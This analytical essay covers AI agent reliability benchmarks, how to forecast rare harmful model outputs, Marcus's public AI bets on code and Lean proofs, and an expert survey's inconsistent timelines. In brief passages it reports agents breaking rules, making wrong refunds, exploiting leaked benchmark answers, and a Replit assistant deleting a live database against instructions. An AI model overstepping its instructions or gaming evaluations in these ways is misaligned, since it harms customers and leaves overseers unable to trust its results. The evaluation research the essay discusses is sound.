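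These scores can be too high or too low. If an agent issues a return without asking the customer to confirm, it breaks the policy but still passes if the database ends up right. Later researchers also found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. If those errors made all 24 impossible to pass, a perfect agent would have scored 52%.

τ-bench has had several successors. In τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, 114 telecom tasks let the customer use tools as well as the agent, as when a support line asks a caller to change a setting on their phone. τ-trait, described in *CAST* (2026), gives the simulated customers more varied personalities and adds telehealth.

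### Twelve measures

Repeating a task shows one kind of unreliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures in four groups, drawing on how engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power judge reliability.

| Group | Measure | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
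| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost and running time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much it keeps when data formats and tool names change |
| | Wording | How much it keeps when someone rephrases the request |
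| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence |
| | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident about its successes than about its failures |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between its confidence and the result, which reflects both of the above |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which it breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when it does break one |

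To measure outcome consistency, they run each task five times. If p̂ is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2p̂ − 1)². The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and it approaches 0 as the split becomes more even. With unlimited runs, the first agent in the example would score 1 and the second would score 0.64. With only five runs, the second would average about 0.71, because five runs often all have the same outcome by chance. Even an agent that passed or failed each run by coin toss would average 0.2.

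The overall reliability score averages the group scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One was the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors. The other was GAIA, 165 questions that an assistant answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. They made about a fifth of the tool calls fail, rewrote requests with typos and abbreviations, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. Another language model then checked the transcripts for broken rules.

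The agents coped well with failing tools, but some were much less accurate when the same request was worded differently. They tended to choose similar actions from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways. Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

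Newer models also estimated their overall success rate better, but this didn't always help them recognise which tasks they had failed. On the airline tasks, most agents' confidence distinguished failures from successes no better than chance. With those agents, a business that handed the least confident tenth of conversations to its staff could expect to catch about as many failures as if it had picked the conversations at random.

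### Did reliability stand still?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, average accuracy across the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

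In this finding, "reliability" refers to the nature of an agent's failures, while accuracy refers to how often it fails, as Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *New Paper*, an article about the study. They designed the reliability measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise the score. An agent that fails the same tasks every time therefore gets full marks for outcome consistency, and an agent with low accuracy gets full marks for robustness if its accuracy is just as low when its tools break.

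Customers usually mean something else. They want to know whether the agent will do the job today and do it again tomorrow, which is what pass^k measures. With five runs per task, the published figures are enough to work out pass^2, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed:

pass^2 = accuracy − (5/16) × (1 − outcome consistency).

The table applies this to four agents from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The last, Claude 3 Haiku, is the oldest model in the study.

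| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Overall reliability | Chance that two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 74% |
| 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 71% |
| 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 20% |
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 8% |

The two agents in the middle have the same overall reliability, but one is more than three times as likely to answer a question correctly twice. Agents have become much more reliable in the everyday sense of the word. The study supports a narrower claim, that their remaining failures are about as hard to anticipate as before, which matters to anyone who has to plan for them. Readers could easily mistake this for the claim that agents are hardly more dependable than in 2024.

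Calling the improvement in reliability "small" is debatable even on the study's own scale. Claude 3 Haiku is 0.31 short of a perfect overall reliability score and the best agent is 0.13 short, so more than half of the gap has closed. The gap in accuracy closed by about three quarters over the same period. Reliability lagged behind accuracy, but by less than a graph of the two scores would suggest. The six most accurate agents on the dashboard are also the six most reliable.

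*New Paper* acknowledges that a straight line through its results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but says this is unlikely because going from 99% to 99.9% will probably be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The paper also accepts that reliability would stop mattering if accuracy were high enough. For unsupervised work with high stakes, it puts the necessary accuracy at 99.9% to 99.999%, and it expresses doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level.

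### Two benchmarks, one of them with 26 tasks

The airline results come from few tasks, so differences of a few points between agents mean little. For an agent that scores 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points if all 130 runs are independent, and about 15 points if every run of a given task has the same result. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

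Faults in the benchmarks also affected the scores. Before the final version of the study, agents working on GAIA could sometimes find the answer in an accessible file or on a website that hosted a copy of the benchmark. Princeton closed these loopholes and corrected the formula for outcome consistency, which had given a score of zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed at all. The first version of the study therefore understated how consistent the agents were.

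A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, objected that neither benchmark covers fields such as medicine or law, where mistakes are more serious. The reviewer also questioned the equal weighting of the groups, since a bank would care much more about wrong payments than about variable running costs. Another objection was that the safety scores depend on an AI judge whose reliability is unknown. The judge was GPT-4o, an older and weaker model than many of those it was marking.

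Two benchmarks are enough to refute the claim that better accuracy always brings better reliability, but not to establish how reliable agents are in general. Results differ even between these two, with reliability improving moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark. Where possible, they set the models to always choose the most likely next word, which removes one source of variation, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested. The models also predate the strongest ones of late 2026.

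The published figures show how much accuracy has improved on τ-bench. The best average across τ-bench and GAIA is 80.0%, and no agent scored above 79.2% on GAIA, so at least one agent must have solved more than 80% of τ-bench's cleaned-up airline tasks.

### From a thousand tests to a million customers

An agent can pass every test of this kind and still have a serious fault. Suppose it does something disastrous in one in 100,000 conversations. A test of 130 conversations has about a 0.13% chance of including such a failure, and a test of 1,000 has about a 1% chance. A company that handles 100,000 conversations a day will see one such failure a day on average. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 test conversations without a failure.

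In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from a small test by estimating each query's chance of producing a harmful answer. A model's answers vary, so a query that produces a harmless answer once may have a small chance of producing a harmful one another time. Two queries could both pass an ordinary test even though one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance.

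They then look at how the highest of these chances grows as the number of queries increases. If Q(n) is the chance of a bad answer that only one query in n exceeds, they found that it roughly follows

log(1/Q(n)) = A × n^(−b),

where A and b are constants. They fit the constants to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the curve to larger values of n.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one in 10^6 chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60. A test of 1,000 queries would probably show no bad answers, but it would still give good reason to expect them once the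 system handles many more queries.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger, held-out sets of queries. They tested whether Claude models would give out dangerous chemical and biological information, and whether the models would choose multiple-choice answers that involved behavior such as seeking power. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

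Across a wider range of test sizes, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 50. Many of these errors matter less in practice because the predicted and actual probabilities were both tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the queries instead of concentrating on the riskiest. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer think a model is safer than it is.

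The forecasts assume that queries after release will resemble those in the test. They can fail if customers start using the product in a new way, or if an attacker studies the model and adapts, as the researchers who attacked KataGo did.

Even without such a change, ten queries are few to base a forecast on, and a different random sample could give a noticeably different curve. The test may also contain no example of the worst kind of query. If one customer in 50,000 has an account in a format that makes the agent delete it, a test of 1,000 customers will probably include none of them, and the results may give no hint of the problem. Jones and colleagues' largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries but haven't tested it at that scale.

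Forecasts for agents would also be expensive. Jones and colleagues mostly studied specific pieces of text, whose probability they could calculate from the model without generating many answers. Many different conversations could end with an agent refunding the wrong customer, so a tester can't calculate that probability the same way and would have to run each request many times. A τ-bench retail conversation cost about 61 cents in 2024. Running 1,000 requests 1,000 times each, enough to detect chances of around one in a thousand, would have cost about $610,000.

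### When inconsistency does no harm

If someone can easily check the result and try again, the second agent in the example is better, because retries fix most of its failures and none of the first agent's. The first agent nevertheless scores higher on outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that consistency isn't always desirable, citing a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time.

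Retrying doesn't help once the agent has done something it can't undo. In τ-bench's shop, a customer can exchange items from a delivered order only once, so an agent that makes the wrong exchange can't correct it with another. Rabanser and colleagues mention a more serious case, in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. For work like this, the agent's chance of getting a request right on the first attempt matters, and its chance of getting all of a day's requests right may matter even more.

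The effects of wrong information can be just as hard to undo. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral, and the airline refused the refund because its policy didn't allow one. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. The customer had no reason to ask the chatbot again, although a second attempt might have produced the right answer.

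Inconsistency can also be unfair, even when each decision is easy to reverse. If an agent approves a refund on three attempts out of five, two customers with identical claims can get opposite answers. The refused customer may never learn that asking again could have worked, while one who does learn this can keep asking until the agent agrees.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without supervision than for those whose work a person reviews. A business can often add a check to a task that an agent would otherwise do unsupervised. For example, it can let an agent prepare a refund but hold the payment until a person or a separate program has compared it with the order. The agent can then make several attempts before any money is paid. The check takes time and has to catch the errors that matter, but it is much easier to arrange for a payment than for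 advice that a customer acts on at once.

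## Public bets on AI: the arbitrary kitchen and the bug-free program

A business can decide how often its agent has to succeed, but two people betting on AI have to agree on that, preferably before either knows the result. The Carmack–Atwood bet on self-driving cars left room to argue over the meaning of "Level 5". A broader set of tests by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus leaves similar room to argue over "arbitrary", "reliably" and "bug-free".

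In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human intelligence, by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. He listed five things AI would not be able to do in 2029: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a large program without bugs, and turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. If AI managed at least three, Marcus would lose. Other people soon raised the stake to $500,000, but a week later Musk still hadn't replied.

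The letter's phrase is "an arbitrary kitchen". Three days later, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the tests for readers of Fortune in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, but wrote "any old random kitchen". Marcus probably meant the same thing both times, but the two phrases suggest different tests. An arbitrary kitchen could be any kitchen he picks, including one chosen because the robot will struggle there. A random kitchen is drawn by chance, so it will usually be fairly ordinary. The same difference explains the gap between the 92% and 11% chances in Vendler's bag of marbles.

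In June 2024 Marcus settled another ambiguity by adding that a single system must pass the three tests. The original wording could also be read as allowing a different system for each test, which is much easier to achieve.

### Eight tasks out of ten by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Marcus agreed a second bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91%.

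| Task | 2022 letter | 2024 bet |
|---|---|---|
| Film | "watch a movie and tell you accurately what is going on" | A new "mainstream movie"; must also know when to laugh |
| Novel | "reliably answer questions" about it | The same, for new "mainstream novels" |
| Kitchen | "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen" | Dropped |
| Code | "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" | Same words |
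| Proofs | Convert "arbitrary proofs" into checkable form | Same words, with a footnote that defines a test |

They left out the kitchen because they didn't want the result to depend on robot hardware. The six new tasks are writing short biographies and obituaries, learning "almost any new video game" within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, writing books good enough for a Pulitzer, writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel. "Almost any" allows for a few games the system can't learn that quickly, which "arbitrary" doesn't. A later amendment specifies that the biographies and obituaries should match those in the New York Times in length and quality.

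The judges also have more freedom than the 2022 letter gave anyone. They can count a task as feasible even if nobody has done it, provided it would take about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The ten tasks can't be split among ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring is allowed.

Although some of its wording is weaker, the second bet is harder for AI to win. AI can miss only two tasks, so it has to manage at least one of the three prize-winning ones. Early in 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also thought this bet was harder. *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows them giving AI a 96% chance of passing more than two of the 2022 tests before 2030, but Brundage only a 17% chance of winning.

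Neither bet is settled. In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. That may be a fair count of public demonstrations, but the judges have to decide what is feasible, so a task that nobody has properly tried could still count for Brundage.

### Could Marcus lose?

Readers of the 2022 letter complained that Marcus had made his side of the bet almost impossible to lose. They argued that a very capable AI might fail the kitchen test because nobody had built it good enough hands, and that no programmer could write 10,000 lines of code without a bug unless they were allowed to test and fix it. One reader asked whether an average person could pass three of the five tests.

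Marcus had explained in the letter that he wanted general tests because developers have huge amounts of data about common situations and very little about rare ones. A system that handles the common ones can therefore make a problem look nearly solved. A few weeks earlier, a Tesla summoned remotely by its owner had driven into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. Marcus argued that rare situations are a bigger problem in homes than on roads because every home is different.

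This is a good reason to let someone other than the developer choose the kitchen, but not to demand perfection. Marcus's own definition of AGI in the letter requires only reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". In 2026 he wrote of things that smart people "can (usually) do" and machines can't, but the "bug-free" requirement has no such qualifier.

| Reading | What would establish it | Would a skilled human pass? |
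|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, strict: cooks in every kitchen | A check of every kitchen; an opponent needs only one failure to refute it | No, some have no working stove |
| Kitchen, ordinary: cooks competently in nearly all homes it hasn't seen | 59 randomly drawn homes without a failed meal, for a 95% success rate | Yes |
| Code, strict: every large program it writes is free of bugs | A proof for each program, against an exact specification | No |
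| Code, ordinary: its large programs have no more faults than a good team's | Perhaps 100 projects set by non-experts, with faults counted over a year of use and human teams given the same projects | Yes, as part of a team |
| Proofs, strict: converts every published proof, step by step | Impossible, since some published proofs are wrong | No |
| Proofs, ordinary: converts correct proofs whose background is already in checkable form | 20 papers from different fields, all converted | A group of specialists might, given years |

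### The kitchen

The figure of 59 homes comes from the success-run formula at 95% confidence. The homes would have to be a random sample of a stated population, such as homes in one country with a working cooker, and somebody would have to define a failed meal. If Marcus picked the homes instead, he could choose ones with unlabelled jars and a stove that lights only with a match. A robot that failed there might still cook well in most homes.

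Robots in late 2026 seem to be a long way from passing even the ordinary test. Rodney Brooks, whom Marcus quotes, said that no humanoid robot in use was "on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human". A robot exactly 1% as productive would need 50 hours to make a dinner that takes a person half an hour. Brooks's remark doesn't cover laboratory prototypes or other kinds of robot, and he gave no figures for cooking. Marcus based the kitchen test on an easier one from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, which asks a robot to make a cup of coffee in a strange house. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for coffee was only about two minutes.

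A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because it could come from the robot's clumsy hands or the model's poor judgement. One way to separate the two would be to have the model direct an inexperienced person by video. If that person made a decent dinner in nearly every home, the model would mainly be lacking a capable robot.

### The program

Suppose a programmer leaves one lasting mistake in every 2,000 lines, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that a 10,000-line program has none is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. To deliver bug-free programs of that length 95% of the time, the programmer would have to average one mistake in about 195,000 lines. The same arithmetic applies to moves in the Tower of Hanoi, except that programmers can go back and correct mistakes they find.

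A proof can rule out every bug, which tests can't do. In *Lean*, a March 2026 talk, de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib, a widely used file-compression program, in a language that supports proofs, and then proved the new version correct for every possible input. This is good evidence that AI can produce a useful program with a worst-case guarantee. But the AI started from existing code rather than a non-expert's description, and compression has an unusually exact standard of success, because decompressing a file must return the original. One such program also doesn't show that AI can do this reliably.

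For ordinary software, evidence about how much code agents write is much easier to find than evidence about bugs discovered in it later. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, which found that agents increased the amount of code but not of finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough. Teams evidently don't assume that agents' code is free of bugs, but they don't assume that of their colleagues' code either, so the study doesn't show whose code has more bugs. That comparison would take defect records from similar projects by agents and by people. Without them, we can't tell whether the claim holds on its ordinary reading.

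### The proofs

Mathematicians call the fifth task formalisation, and most who do it use Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. An ordinary published proof leaves out most of the steps this requires because its readers can fill them in.

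The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the structure of the proofs task in the second bet. After he discussed it with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had originally framed it, Marcus and Brundage made the task easier. The proofs may now rely only on results that are in existing formal libraries or that the system can reach by reading a limited number of extra pages. The terms list that number as "TBA". The system succeeds if it converts 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

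This replaces a universal claim with a test that somebody could run. Twenty successes in a row would support a success rate of at least 86%, at 95% confidence. The test is still hard to pass, because a system needs a true success rate of about 97% to have an even chance. A system that converts 95% of such papers would fail nearly two times in three.

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement. It tested nine models on 341 theorems from advanced mathematical texts, with a limit of $200 per theorem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved 281 of them, or 82%, and 59 were not proved by any model. At 82%, the chance of proving 20 out of 20 is about 2%. But the theorems were harder than the bet requires, because Arnal and colleagues deliberately chose ones whose background is missing from Lean's main library. The bet's budget is also about 5,000 times larger. In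 another respect the task was easier, because human experts had already written the formal statements and the models only had to supply the proofs.

With more resources, AI systems have formalised much larger results. On 4 September 2026, two days after Marcus published his count of approximately zero, Anthropic announced that one of its models had formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise part of a proof himself, compiled and checked the code. According to *FLT* (Xena, 2026), a post on his blog, the code is 13.4 million lines long and the work took 11 days. Smaller formalisations no longer need a company's resources. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician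 with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own papers.

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), around 45% of them came with some Lean code. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published the collection before it had finished formalising it, so this figure isn't a success rate. A paper with code also doesn't necessarily have a formal proof of its main result. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't prove the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result. It later withdrew three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, over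 a sign error.

Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt conceded a separate bet in 2026, over whether AI could write a paper worthy of a leading mathematics journal. Marcus now looks more likely to lose on proofs than on either of the other two tasks examined here. With a budget of a million dollars per paper, AI could probably succeed on 20 out of 20, at least for papers whose background is already in Lean's library.

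Whether these systems "convert" proofs is less clear. Arnal and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved 204 theorems with the textbook's written proofs and 200 without them, so the model was mostly finding its own proofs. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a deliberately faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model returned a correct proof instead. By Harding and Sharadin's test, that output wasn't an attempt at translation, because it didn't follow the original text.

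A new proof is just as good for someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, but it could hide the mistake that a journal editor checking the submitted argument is looking for. The strict reading of the task also fails when the published proof is wrong. The company Axiom ran into this when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in one published argument and had to take another route.

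### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker is sound if every proof it accepts is correct:

∀P (Accepts(P) → Correct(P)).

A sound checker lets no bad proof through. This is a universal claim about the checker, and it covers proofs that nobody has written yet, including any from a model that is trying to cheat. The model can fail 99 times in 100 without making the claim false, because the checker rejects the failures. Human reviewers, by contrast, let some bad patches through.

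A sound checker can pick out any attempt that works, so it also makes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, the right measure of a model. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts would produce at least one correct proof 99.3% of the time. Real attempts are less independent than that. When Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times each on 72 theorems, each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them.

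The checker helps more by reporting the errors in each draft to the model. On 230 of the theorems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 when it could use Lean and revise its work, but only 6 when it had to answer in one attempt without tools.

A claim that a proof checker is sound can be wrong, because the checker is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that examines proofs. It also got past a second, separately written checker, because the version used was outdated and had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. The episode refutes the claim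 that this version of the kernel was sound, but it is very little evidence against the ordinary proofs the kernel had accepted, since nobody could trigger the bug without going around Lean's usual checks. It also shows how hard the strict version of Marcus's code test is, because experts had written this kernel with the single aim of never accepting a false proof.

Lean's developers responded partly by proving properties of checkers. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a new checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close expert supervision. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns the checker into a running program. To reduce the risk from such bugs, Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, used AI to produce a second version in another programming language. Breitner (2026),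 in *Riemann con leche*, recounts how mathematicians used the new checker in November to examine an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker can't determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove that version would discover the mistake. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *CAM-Bench* (2026) warns that a Lean statement can leave out an assumption, weaken the conclusion or change a quantifier and still compile. If "for every n" in Fermat's theorem became "for some n", a proof for cubes alone would pass the checker, and mathematicians have had such a proof since the eighteenth century.

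An expert can catch such a slip in a two-line statement, but the statement of Axiom's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, carries a warning that people still need to check that its formal statements match the originals.

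A paper can also claim more than its accompanying code proves. OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside its paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Bastounis and colleagues found an estimate in the paper that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. The theorem that Lean checked is correct, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's stronger estimate has to check it separately.

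A bug-free program also needs an exact statement of what it should do, and Marcus's test makes that harder because a non-expert describes the program. Suppose a shop owner asks for software that gives regular customers a discount. An agent could define a regular customer as someone with ten orders and prove that the program follows that definition in every case. If the owner meant ten orders in the past year, the program is still wrong, and the owner probably can't read the formal statement well enough to notice.

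## An expert survey: "every task" and "all occupations"

Marcus and Brundage could rewrite a task when somebody objected to its wording, but survey respondents have to answer the question as written. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at everything. It worded the question in two ways that should have produced nearly the same answer, but the answers were 69 years apart.

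*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before the survey. They were 15% of those contacted. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions set aside work where being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

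AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) randomly assigned respondents to either the question about tasks or the one about occupations, so a large difference between the groups has to come from the questions rather than the people. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

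For "every task", the average forecast curve reached a 10% probability in 2027 and 50% in 2047, based on 1,714 answers. For "all occupations", it reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, based on 774 answers.

### Why the gap is puzzling

Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that "every job is a bundle of tasks". If machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, that includes every task in every job. The automation of all occupations should therefore come no later than the automation of every task. It could come earlier, since people also do tasks that aren't part of any job.

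Deciding what to do next and making the pieces of a job fit together are also tasks, so "every task" already covers them. The need for this work therefore doesn't show that a job is more than its tasks.

If one event guarantees another, the second must be at least as likely. The task group gave a 50% chance by 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the original method and found that the occupation group's average didn't reach 20% until 2051. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual needs to have contradicted themselves, but the two averages can't both be right if the questions mean what they seem to mean.

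The blogger thezvi asked in *AI Impacts Survey* whether the researchers really expected people to have such machines and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". That forecast would be coherent, but it wouldn't answer either question, because both were about what machines could do.

### Testing the explanations

The survey's other results count against the simplest version of the idea that people who read "every task" picture a typical one. Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and building a payment website, and respondents expected most of them to be feasible within ten years. If respondents had pictured a typical task, they would have given a similar date for "every task", but they put it 24 years away, later than 38 of the 39 tasks.

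Even so, 24 years looks too early for "every". The remaining task, solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was forecast to take 27 years. The comparison isn't exact, because a machine could be better than any mathematician at such problems without having solved one. The date for a whole set of tasks should also be later than the date for the hardest one, unless all the tasks depend on the same breakthrough. If two tasks each have an independent 50% chance of being feasible by 2047, the chance that both will be is 25%.

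A milder version of the explanation fits better, in which people read "every task" as "nearly every task" but take "all occupations" more strictly. If machines could do 95% of tasks, and the missing 5% were scattered at random, they could do every task in only about 21% of occupations with 30 tasks each (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21). At 99%, the figure would be about 74%. Someone who reasoned this way could sensibly put the two milestones decades apart. Nobody asked the respondents how they had read "every", so the survey can't confirm this explanation.

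Thinking about an occupation may also bring its hardest parts to mind. Before asking about all occupations, Grace and colleagues asked the same people about four specific ones. In the revised version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in a journal in 2025 under the same title, the dates for surgeon and AI researcher were both later than the date for "every task". Asking about one occupation was enough to produce the gap, so the word "all" isn't its only cause. Respondents also expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper by about 2042, several years before they expected it to replace an AI researcher.

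The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. After the four occupations, respondents had to name one that they thought would be among the last to be automated, before giving a date for all occupations. Naming a difficult job could easily have made that date later. It can't explain the late dates for surgeon and AI researcher, which respondents had already given.

Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or bans, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if they assumed that such a disruption would rule out automation completely, they would have had to give it a probability above 60% to lower the estimate for 2047 from 50% to under 20%.

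Grace and colleagues suggest two more possibilities from their experience of testing the questions. One is that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The survey answers give little support to this idea. When asked which occupation would be automated last, respondents most often named computer and mathematical work (91 answers). They also expected that in 17 years a machine would be able to wire a new house, well before they expected machines to be able to do "every task".

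The other is that people took full automation to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers, despite the instruction. At least one later work makes this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, states that the estimate for full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists can misread the definition when they have time to study it, some respondents probably misread it during a 16-minute survey, but nobody knows how many.

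Some explanations therefore can't account for the whole 69-year gap, but the data don't show how much each of the others contributes. AI Impacts could learn more by asking some people about all occupations without the preliminary questions, and by adding the sentence about disruption to both versions.

### Years or probabilities

Grace and colleagues also varied how they asked for forecasts. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the probability within a set number of years. For "every task", the average curve reached 50% after 17 years among respondents who gave years, and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities.

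Adamczewski's table of median raw answers shows that the gap between tasks and occupations appears in both formats, so curve-fitting didn't create it.

| What respondents had to supply | Every task | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
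| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

He also found that opinion about all occupations was split. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents gave a chance near zero and many others gave a chance near 100%. The date of 2116 combines the answers of these two groups, and few respondents held the view it suggests.

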